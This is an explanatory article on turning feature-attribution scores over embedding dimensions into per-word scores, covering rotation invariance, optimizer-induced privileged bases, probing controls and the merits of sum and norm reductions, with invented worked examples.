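# Turning explanation scores on embedding dimensions into scores on words

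## Words, vectors and explanation scores

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's individual predictions by giving each input feature a score for its part in the prediction. A neural network that processes text represents each word as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many attribution methods treat each number as a feature and score it separately. People who read explanations usually want one score per word. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, use the term "composition scheme" for a rule that combines the scores on the numbers in a word's vector into one score for the word.

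Older text models did not need this step. A bag-of-words model represents a document by how often each word occurs in it, so every input feature is already a word. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the word counts into a probability. A large positive weight for "excellent" shows directly that the word moves the prediction towards "favourable". Replacing word counts with vectors improved the predictions, but the weights could no longer be read directly as the effects of words.

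### From a review to an output score

A sentiment classifier estimates whether a text expresses a favourable opinion. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, uses the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as an example. The correct label is negative, but the classifier in the example gives that label a probability of only 0.18. Someone who wants to repair the classifier would like to know which words caused the error.

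A shorter, invented review, "dull but charming", is enough to follow the computation. The classifier first splits the text into tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, either a word or a piece of a word; here each of the three words is one token. The model also holds an embedding table, with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and it replaces each token by the matching row. That row is the token's embedding, and one position in it is an embedding dimension. Training sets the numbers, along with all the other weights of the network. With four dimensions, the three embeddings might be:

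| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| charming | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Embeddings usually have far more than four dimensions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used 60 for their sentiment classifiers, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, used 100. Whatever the size, a text of *n* tokens with *d* dimensions each becomes a table of *n* rows and *d* columns. Large language models also start from such a table, and *DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method for them, writes the input in this form.

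The remaining layers compute an output score from the table. This score is a single number, such as the probability of "favourable" or the raw value from which the model computes that probability. An attribution explains one such number. A model that writes text produces a new set of outputs at every step, so explaining a whole sentence requires repeating the attribution for each generated token.

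### How attribution methods assign scores

Let *f* be the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ its input, with *m* features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_m)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that stands for "no information". They require one because blaming a cause for an outcome implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of the embedding for text.

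*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the six methods that recur below into a common notation, which the formulas here simplify slightly. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in the set *S* keep their values and all others take their baseline values, and *N* is the set of all features.

- **Gradient:** $\partial f / \partial x_i$. The score is the rate at which the output changes when feature *i* alone changes by a tiny amount. Some authors keep only its absolute value.
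- **Gradient times input:** $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. This multiplies the rate of change by the feature's actual value, as one would multiply a coefficient by a variable in a linear regression.
- **Integrated gradients:** $(x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$, where $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature *i* at the point that lies a fraction *t* of the way from the baseline to the input. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled.
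- **Occlusion:** $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. One removes a feature, or a group of features, and records how far the output falls.
- **LIME:** choose weights *w* that minimise $\sum_S \pi(S)\,\bigl(v(S) - w_0 - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\bigr)^2$, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero weights small. The method removes many different sets of features, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and takes the weights of that model as scores; $\pi(S)$ gives more influence to altered inputs that stay close to the original.
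- **Shapley value:** $\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$. The score is the average change in output when feature *i* joins the features already present, over all orders in which the features could arrive.

A gradient describes the model only near the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients with this limitation in mind. They consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients returns a score of 1 because the path from 0 to 2 includes the section where the function rises.

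That score equals the whole change in output, and the equality holds in general. Completeness means that all the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property whenever the function is smooth enough to integrate, and the Shapley value has it by construction. According to Sarpong and Commey, gradient times input has it only when the model is linear.

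The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), an example from Sarpong and Commey, shows how the definitions differ. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature ½, and these scores add up to the change in output, which is 1. Gradient times input gives each feature 1, and so does occlusion, because setting either feature to zero makes the product zero. Those scores add up to 2. With a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline.

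Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also give different scores. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the first feature because it is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value splits the output evenly between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

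None of the six formulas specifies what a feature is. Gradients require inputs that can vary continuously, so for text the features are normally the embedding dimensions. Occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value need only the model's outputs on altered inputs, and their features can be whole words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, explicitly allows the explanation to use a list of words marked present or absent even when the classifier computes with embeddings.

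### Faithfulness and plausibility

When methods return different scores for the same prediction, researchers use two standards to choose between them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice often means how well it matches the words people would mark as the reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

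Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can measure faithfulness.

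Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, because people can supply the expected answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a hate-speech benchmark whose annotators highlighted the text that justified their labels. Ding and Koehn derive the expected answers from grammar. When a language model correctly predicts a plural verb, at least one plural noun before the verb should score higher than every singular noun before it.

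Faithfulness has no answer key, because anyone who could write one would already understand the model. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. One common test deletes the tokens with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing these tokens on the model's output, and sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when only these tokens remain. Ding and Koehn test consistency instead. Replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy" in a sentence about a gift should not change how the model picks the next pronoun, so the scores should stay roughly the same.

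Each test has its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful on every input. They propose assessing how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

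### The table of scores

A gradient method gives every cell of the *n*-by-*d* input table a score of its own, so its output is another *n*-by-*d* table. Suppose that the gradient of the "favourable" output with respect to the embedding of "dull" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5). Gradient times input multiplies this, position by position, with the embedding (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.4). With similar invented gradients for the other two tokens, the result is:

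| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.30 | −0.80 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| but | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| charming | −0.20 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

These twelve numbers are dimension scores. Positive scores count towards "favourable" and negative scores count against it. The reader wants three token scores, which the rows do not give directly. The row for "charming", for example, has two positive scores and two negative ones.

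Li and colleagues printed such tables as heat maps. Their heat map for "I hate the movie" has one row per word and 60 cells per row, which makes 240 scores for four words. Colour shows the absolute value of the gradient. The row for "hate" is easy to pick out by eye, but nearly equal rows are harder to compare this way, and looking at the rows doesn't give a number for each word that one could rank or test.

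One can also represent a token by a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's place and zeros everywhere else, and take gradients with respect to that vector. This does not remove the extra axis. Madsen and colleagues point out that each token then has one score for every vocabulary entry, and these scores still have to be reduced to one.

Spreadsheets do not raise this difficulty in the same form. A model that predicts loan defaults from age, income and debt takes one number per column, and every column has a name, so a loan officer can read a score on "income" as an explanation. Images are closer to text, because a colour picture has three numbers for each pixel, one per colour channel. But there are only three channels, each with a plain meaning such as the amount of red, and people look at areas of a picture more than at single pixels, so a map of pixel scores is readable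 even when individual values are noisy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the basic unit, which in text is a word represented by a whole vector.

### Two cases

What one has to do with the dimension scores depends on where the explanation method enters the model.

In one case, the scores are computed at the token embeddings, which gives a table like the one above. Each score belongs to one known token; for example, the −0.80 belongs to "dull". Getting one score per token still requires a reduction, a rule that turns the *d* numbers in a token's row into a single number. The choice of rule matters even in the toy example, since the row for "dull" adds up to −1.20, while its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.88 and has no sign. *ABLE* (2026), which uses gradient times input to compare current language models, performs the reduction without producing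 the row of separate scores, because it multiplies each token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products in a single step.

In the other case, the method is applied later, to a document vector, which is a single vector for the whole text that the system makes by combining, or pooling, the token embeddings. *VISTA* (2026), for example, adds up the embeddings of all tokens in a prompt. For "dull but charming", the sum is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5, −0.1). A classifier that takes this vector as its input has four input features, so any attribution method that scores those features returns four scores for the whole review, none of which belongs to a particular word. To explain the prediction in terms of words, one has to divide the *d* scores among the *n* tokens, and Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no theory supported doing so.

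The same classifier can fall under either case. If the software can follow the gradient back through the pooling step to the individual embeddings, it produces the full table with one row per token. If a company has stored only the document vectors, or gets them from an outside service, the explanation contains only *d* scores. In the example, the second dimension of the document vector is 0.1, and nobody can tell from that value alone that "dull" contributed −1.0 to it and "charming" 0.9.

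## Why a single embedding dimension is hard to read

An attribution over embedding dimensions produces results such as "dimension 212 contributed 0.4". The attribution method's formula defines the 0.4 exactly, but "dimension 212" means only the 212th number in a list, so the reader learns nothing about the text or why the model produced its output.

In a word-count vector, the 212th position would correspond to a word, and the 0.4 would be that word's score. The reader would know which word the score was about, though the score may still be unreliable. Mohammadi and colleagues note that when several words tend to appear together and jointly predict an outcome, such as the disease code for a discharge letter, the model divides the weight among them, and a less important word that appears alone can get a larger weight.

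*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first vector models of word meaning had readable dimensions, because each one stood for a context word. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods for training embeddings, condensed this information into fewer dimensions, which no longer stood for particular words. This training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. That goal concerns the distances between whole vectors, and many different sets of coordinates achieve it equally well.

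### The rotation argument

The main argument against reading single dimensions runs as follows.

1. The first thing a network normally does with an embedding *e*, a row of *d* numbers, is to multiply it by a matrix of weights *W*. The rest of the network receives only the product *eW*.
2. Rotating the embedding space means multiplying every embedding by a matrix *Q* whose transpose reverses the rotation, so that $QQ^\top = I$.
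3. Suppose that someone replaces every embedding *e* by *eQ* and the weights *W* by $Q^\top W$. The product is now $eQQ^\top W = eW$, exactly as before, and the model makes the same prediction on every possible text.
4. The dimensions have nevertheless changed, because each new one is a mixture of old ones.
5. Anything that the predictions alone could reveal about dimension 1 would have to hold for both versions of the model. Dimension 1 holds different quantities in the two versions, so the predictions cannot reveal what it stands for.

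The invented review "dull but charming" shows what this does to the scores. Take a rotation that leaves dimensions 3 and 4 alone and turns the first two by about 37 degrees: the new dimension 1 is 0.8 times the old one minus 0.6 times the old dimension 2, and the new dimension 2 is 0.6 times the old dimension 1 plus 0.8 times the old one. The gradients rotate in the same way as the embeddings. Gradient times input then gives:

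| Token | Dim. 1 before | Dim. 1 after | Dim. 2 before | Dim. 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.30 | −0.96 | −0.80 | −0.14 |
| but | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| charming | −0.20 | +0.17 | +0.90 | +0.53 |

For "dull", most of the explanation score moves from dimension 2 to dimension 1. For "charming", dimension 1 switches from counting against "favourable" to counting for it. The model's predictions are the same for every review, and the two scores in each row still have the same total.

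In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token's embedding enters a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. A rotation of the embeddings therefore has to be carried through all of those layers. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this can be done without changing the model's output. They multiply the embedding table and each matrix that writes to the stream by *Q*, and each matrix that reads from the stream and the final output matrix by $Q^\top$. Between layers, many transformers also divide each vector by its length (RMSNorm). Rotations preserve length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. A rotation would not commute with the nonlinear functions inside the layers, but it cancels before reaching them and returns in the matrix that follows,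 as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Other transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates. This subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices. The converted model produces the same output, and the theorem covers it.

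Ashkboos and colleagues use this result to shrink models. They rotate the vectors so that the least important directions line up with single coordinates, then delete those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on tasks for which it was given no examples. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the invariance directly in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) by applying random rotations to a trained transformer that used a form of RMSNorm. The rotations raised the error slightly on average, presumably through rounding, but by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting values.

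Embeddings from word2vec, GloVe and an older method, latent semantic analysis, are even less constrained. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out that all three training objectives depend on the embedding matrix *V* only through its product *UV* with a second matrix, which represents contexts. For any invertible matrix *C*, the pair $UC^{-1}$ and *CV* has the same product, so the objective has the same value for *V* and *CV*. *C* can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. Training starts from random numbers, so each run also ends up with its own orientation. According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), the distance between a word's vectors from two separate runs is therefore not meaningful.

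### Axes that training favours

The argument limits what one can infer from predictions. Training could still put something special on the axes, and in transformers it does.

If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread over all *d* coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. But in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached absolute values above 6, far out in the tails. They also measured kurtosis, which equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme values are common. It was well above 3 on the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same vectors.

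They then tried to rule out possible causes. The extreme values persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version with no preferred direction. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. The models learned just as well, and the extreme values moved with the axes on which the layers computed. The remaining candidate was the optimizer, Adam (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), although Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it.

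Adam rescales the update of each weight by a running average of that weight's own squared gradients. Squaring numbers one by one and then mixing them gives a different result from mixing them first, so Adam's path through training depends on the axes. Plain gradient descent has no such step. Later experiments support the suspicion:

- A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a language model with 12 million parameters and found that they disappeared when stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.
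- *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running averages in a rotated coordinate system, which all but eliminated the extreme values.
- Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention layers and so began as the same function. Gradient descent kept them together. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant weight products were 56% apart.

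Singh's experiment was on attention weights, so for embeddings it is evidence only about the mechanism. The effect of the optimizer can also be modest. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports small differences between models trained with Adam and with Muon, an optimizer unaffected by such rotations, and Muon had the less extreme values on only four of the eight benchmarks. The axes are also of some use to Adam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of all the parameters, and that performance drops less when the rotation stays within layers.

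Operations that treat each coordinate separately also make the choice of axes matter, if they act before a weight matrix can undo the rotation. Max pooling, for instance, forms a document vector by taking the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. In the toy review, this gives 0.5 and 0.9 for the first two dimensions. Rotating that result gives −0.14 and 1.02, whereas rotating the tokens before pooling gives 1.00 and 0.48. Rotating the embeddings in a system that pools this way can therefore change its output, so the argument above does not apply to it as it stands.

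*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight language models, each of which had between 4 and 38 coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 extreme coordinates to zero lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only the extreme coordinates and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted just 195 different tokens across 50,000 texts, most often "the". In five of the eight models, the extreme coordinates push the model towards common words. The other three deviated from this pattern in various ways.

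This is compatible with *S2D* (2026), although that paper describes the extreme magnitudes as mostly by-products of optimization. *QuaRot* (2024) removes the extreme values from language models with a rotation that leaves the output unchanged, so whatever the coordinates contribute is preserved when it is no longer aligned with an axis. The output depends on the push towards common words, but that push does not have to be in coordinate 212. Even so, this helps someone reading an explanation only a little, because the rough label "frequent word" applies to only a few dozen of several thousand coordinates, and those are in the last layer, not at the input.

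### Making the dimensions readable

Researchers have also tried to replace the axes with better ones. The mildest option is to rotate the space into a standard position. Carrington and colleagues show that a few extra conditions, such as perpendicular columns in a fixed order, make each word's embedding unique, but a unique axis need not correspond to an idea that a person would recognise. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues chose coordinates by how the network uses them, on the theory that a description unaffected by redundant parameters would be easier to interpret. A related technique in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) found more relevant features than a standard method in small networks for arithmetic and image recognition, but brought no substantial improvement on language models.

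Another approach defines an axis by a pair of opposite words. In the toy example, subtracting the embedding of "dull" from that of "charming" gives the direction (−0.9, 1.9, 0.4, −0.9). To place a token on this axis, one multiplies its embedding by the direction, position by position, adds up the products and divides by the direction's length. "Dull" is at −1.13, "but" at 0.07 and "charming" at 1.19. Rotating the whole space doesn't change these values, because the axis rotates along with the words that define it. However, the researcher chose the axis, and the classifier may not use it.

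Sparse embeddings use many more dimensions but set nearly all of them to zero for any given word, in the hope that each remaining number will stand for one recognisable thing. Sparse autoencoders apply this idea to vectors inside a trained model. An autoencoder converts each vector into a much longer list of feature values and is trained to rebuild the vector accurately from that list while keeping few features active. Researchers then name each feature by inspecting the texts that activate it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying that feature changed the model's output in predictable ways, which is better evidence of what it represents than a matching name alone. They also cite critics who found that such features can fail to detect the concepts they supposedly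 encode, and comparisons in which simple prompting steered a model better than its features did.

Another option is to build a readable vector from the start by asking a language model a fixed list of questions about a text ("Does it express disappointment?") and recording each answer as one dimension. The labels are then as clear as the questions. But a classifier that runs on these answers is a new model, so explaining it does not explain the classifier that ran on dense embeddings.

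Instead of labelling dimensions, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *SemCSE-Multi*, translate a whole vector into a sentence. They worked with 37,786 papers on invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new ecosystems, and proceeded in stages:

1. A language model summarised each abstract several times from a single point of view, such as the hypothesis or the species.
2. For each point of view, an embedding model learned to place summaries of the same abstract close together, in a space of 150 dimensions. A further model then learned to predict all of these vectors directly from the abstract.
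3. A small network learned to convert one such vector into five artificial token embeddings. A second language model, whose own weights stayed fixed, received them as input and learned to reproduce the summary.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the decoder on 954 other abstracts by measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. For summaries of the general hypothesis, with Llama 3 8B as the language model, perplexity was 5.86 with the matching vector, 22.52 with a different abstract's vector, and 53.88 with no vector. The vector therefore carries specific information about its text. The decoder worked less well for recommendations, which few abstracts contain (13.14 with the matching vector, 27.14 with a different abstract's). Some phrases in a decoded sentence may also come from the language model rather than the vector, because the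 model can fill gaps with whatever is usual in the field. The method also needs a large set of vectors with matching descriptions, which they had only because of how they trained their embeddings.

### Does predicting a property show that it is there?

Researchers often keep the ordinary embeddings and look for named properties in them. They use feature norms, which are lists of properties that people have assigned to words. They train a model to predict these properties from the embeddings, and if it succeeds on new words, they conclude that the embeddings contain information about the properties.

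Herasimchyk and colleagues tested whether the conclusion follows. They took 768-dimensional embeddings from the input layer of the language model BERT and used three sets of norms. The McRae norms list properties such as "bird" for 541 nouns, the Buchanan norms do the same for 4,436 words, and the Binder norms give ratings from 0 to 6 for about 530 words on qualities such as brightness. For prediction, they used a form of linear regression and a small neural network, which performed almost identically once properly tuned.

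The control experiments kept the method but changed its input or what it had to predict. One used the norms themselves as input, so that all the information was available. Another reassigned properties at random but left each word with the same number of them. A third replaced every value with the difference in number of letters between the word and the name of the property. The table gives the results for the regression. The score for McRae and Buchanan measures how well the ten highest-ranked properties match the true ones, while the score for Binder is a rank correlation. A perfect score is 1 in both cases.

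| What the method had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, from the norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Randomly reassigned properties, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences in letter count, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

On the McRae norms, BERT scores 0.25, and even perfect information scores only 0.27. A low score may therefore reflect the method's ceiling, and comparing scores between sets of norms reveals little about which set the embeddings capture better. Randomly reassigned properties score far higher than random numbers, although BERT can't have learned either. On the Binder norms, the letter counts score nearly as high as the real ratings (the paper's text gives 0.73 instead of 0.71, and reports no significant difference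 from 0.74). Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the letter counts give many properties the same rank, which would make the correlation uninformative.

They also replaced the categories in the McRae norms, so that a raven might become a fruit and a building, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is less striking given that the experiment left all other properties intact. Nouns in these norms have more than 13 properties on average, and "raven" has three categories.

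A different measure separated real norms from nonsense more clearly. For each word, Herasimchyk and colleagues checked how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also its neighbours in the prediction. On the Binder norms, the share was 0.56 for real ratings and 0.30 for letter counts. They conclude that words that are similar in the norms are also similar in the embeddings, but that this does not show which properties make them similar. For example, BERT may place "raven" near "crow" without any part of the vector representing "has feathers".

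The study covers one model's input embeddings and one family of methods, and it does not rule out that the embeddings contain some of these properties. It shows that successful prediction is weak evidence that they do, especially without controls like these. The criticism does not apply to an axis between opposite words if one treats the axis as a definition rather than a discovery. The name given to a sparse autoencoder feature has better support when changing the feature changes the output as the name suggests. Even then, a property that the embedding contains may not affect a particular prediction.

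### From readable dimensions to words

Even if every dimension had a fitting name, an explanation of the toy review could show that the charming–dull axis contributed 0.4. The reader would know what kind of consideration influenced the model, but not which word in the review it came from.

If the scores are for token embeddings, "dull" might score −0.8 on charm, +0.1 on formality and −0.2 on energy, and someone who wants one number for "dull" still has to combine them. A document vector has no separate scores for individual words. Adding up the three token embeddings puts the review at 0.13 on the charming–dull axis. That value is easy to read, but it is almost neutral because it is the sum of −1.13 from "dull", 1.19 from "charming" and 0.07 from "but".

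## Reducing many scores to one by sums, means and norms

A gradient method applied to token embeddings gives each token a row of *d* scores, which the user has to reduce to one number. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) adopts the L2 norm and the average, the two most common of several rules it found in earlier work. These rules measure different things about the model and can rank the words of a sentence differently.

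### What each reduction measures

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the embedding of one token and $g = (g_1, \dots, g_d)$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. A small step $s$ away from the embedding changes the output by about $g \cdot s = g_1 s_1 + \dots + g_d s_d$. We call $g \cdot s$ the step's first-order effect. Each of the five reductions in use can be interpreted in terms of these effects.

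- **Signed mean of the gradient:** $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j$. This is the first-order effect of raising every coordinate by the same amount, 1/*d*.
- **L1 norm of the gradient:** $\sum_j |g_j|$. This is the largest first-order effect possible when each coordinate may move up or down by at most 1. Dividing it by *d* gives the mean of the absolute values, which ranks the tokens in the same order.
- **L2 norm of the gradient:** $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$. This is the largest first-order effect of a step of length 1 in any direction. The best direction is that of *g* itself, whether or not a word lies there.
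- **Sum of the products, or dot product:** $g \cdot x = \sum_j g_j x_j$. This adds up the dimension scores from gradient times input. It estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to the zero vector.
- **L2 norm of the products:** $\sqrt{\sum_j (g_j x_j)^2}$. This is the length of the row of dimension scores. It equals the largest first-order effect of growing or shrinking each coordinate by its own fraction, when the squares of the fractions add up to 1.

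In the invented review "dull but charming", the gradient for "dull" was (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5, −0.5). The earlier scores fit a gradient of (1.0, −0.5, −1.0, 0.5) for "but" and (0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.4) for "charming". The five reductions then give:

| Reduction | dull | but | charming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean of *g* | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| L1 norm of *g* | 2.40 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| L2 norm of *g* | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
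| Sum of the products | −1.20 | +0.30 | +0.80 |
| L2 norm of the products | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Both norms of the gradient rank "but" as the most important word. The sum gives the largest effect to "dull", and the norm of the products ranks "charming" first. The gradient for "but" is large, so a small change at that position would strongly affect the output. But the embedding of "but" is short, with a length of 0.37, and shrinking it to zero would lower the output by only about 0.30.

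Norms also lose the direction of an effect, because they are never negative. Ding and Koehn needed signed scores for their grammar tests and used the dot product partly for this reason. For example, when a language model continues "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are", the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" favour the wrong verb, "is", so they should have large negative scores.

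The signed mean of the gradient has a sign, but it is useless in a transformer that applies LayerNorm to the embeddings before anything else, as BERT does. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same amount to every coordinate of a token's embedding doesn't change the model's output. The coordinates of *g* therefore add up to zero, and the signed mean is zero for every token in every text.

### From the embedding back to the word

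The sum is not just one convention among several. It follows from treating the word itself as the input.

Let *E* be the embedding table and *o* the token's one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Their product is the token's embedding.

1. The embedding is $x = oE$, so its coordinate *j* is $x_j = \sum_v o_v E_{vj}$, where *v* runs over the vocabulary.
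2. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the indicator of entry *v* is $\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_v} = \sum_j g_j E_{vj} = g \cdot E_v$, where $E_v$ is the embedding of that entry.
3. Gradient times input multiplies this by $o_v$. The result is zero for every entry except the token that is present. For that token $o_v = 1$ and $E_v = x$, so its score is $g \cdot x$.

Applying gradient times input to the word indicator therefore gives the same score as applying it to the embedding dimensions and adding up the row. Madsen and colleagues warn that a one-hot representation leaves one score per vocabulary entry. This is true of the plain gradient, but multiplying by the input sets all but one of those scores to zero, so there is no reduction to choose.

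Subtracting $g \cdot x$ from another of the gradients from step 2, $g \cdot E_v$, gives the first-order effect of replacing the token with entry *v*. The largest of these differences covers only replacements that exist in the vocabulary, whereas the L2 norm of *g* covers changes of a fixed length in every direction.

The derivation carries over to integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Raising the word indicator steadily from 0 to 1 moves the embedding along a straight line from the zero vector to *x*, so the two calculations follow the same path. If the baseline is another token, that token's indicator falls as the word's rises. Both indicators then have a score, and the two scores add up to the sum over the embedding dimensions. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) simply defines a token's integrated-gradients score as this sum,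 and the chain rule gives a reason for the definition.

The derivation covers only the step from dimensions to words. If gradient times input describes the model badly, the word score has exactly the same error.

### Preserving the total

A second argument starts from the scores and makes no use of gradients. Suppose that a reduction has to meet three conditions:

1. A token's score depends only on that token's own dimension scores.
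2. A token whose dimension scores are all zero gets a score of zero.
3. The token scores always add up to the same total as the dimension scores.

Any row of dimension scores can be put in a table where every other token has only zeros. By the second condition, those other tokens score zero, so the remaining token's score must equal the table's total, which is the sum of its row. By the first condition, the token would have the same score in any other table containing that row. The reduction must therefore be the sum for every row.

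If the same rule applies to every token, the second condition follows from the third, because a table of zeros has a total of zero and all its tokens get the same score. Only rules that vary between tokens need the second condition as a separate requirement. Without it, such a rule could always add 5 to the first token's score and subtract 5 from the second's without changing the total.

The first condition rules out computing the norm of each row and rescaling the norms so that they add up to the right total. In the toy review, the dimension scores add up to −0.10, and the norms of the products are 0.88, 0.33 and 0.99. Rescaling gives "dull" −0.040, "but" −0.015 and "charming" −0.045. The total is correct, but "charming" now counts against "favourable", and its score would change if the other words' scores did.

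Averaging the products breaks the third condition only by a factor of *d*. Since *d* is the same for all tokens, the average and the sum give the same ranking, and multiplying the average by *d* recovers the sum. Norms lose more information because they don't reflect how positive and negative entries in a row cancel.

The strength of this argument depends on what the total means. Integrated gradients is complete, so the sum divides a real change in the output among the words. With gradient times input, the total is generally only an estimate, so preserving it matters less. A reader who wants to know how sensitive the model is at each position, rather than how the output is divided among the words, has no reason to accept the third condition.

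### Changing the coordinates

A word's score should not depend on the coordinates used for the embeddings, since changing the coordinates can leave every prediction unchanged. The reductions differ in how well they meet this requirement.

Suppose a token has the two-dimensional embedding *x* = (3, −1) and the gradient *g* = (1, 3). The products are 3 and −3, which have a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24. The two vectors are perpendicular and both have length 3.16, so one can rotate the axes until the first lies along *x* and the second along *g*, which gives *x* = (3.16, 0) and *g* = (0, 3.16). Both products are now 0, and so is their norm. The model has not changed, but as measured by the norm, the word has gone from important to irrelevant. Another rotation makes the products 5 and −5, with a norm of 7.07.

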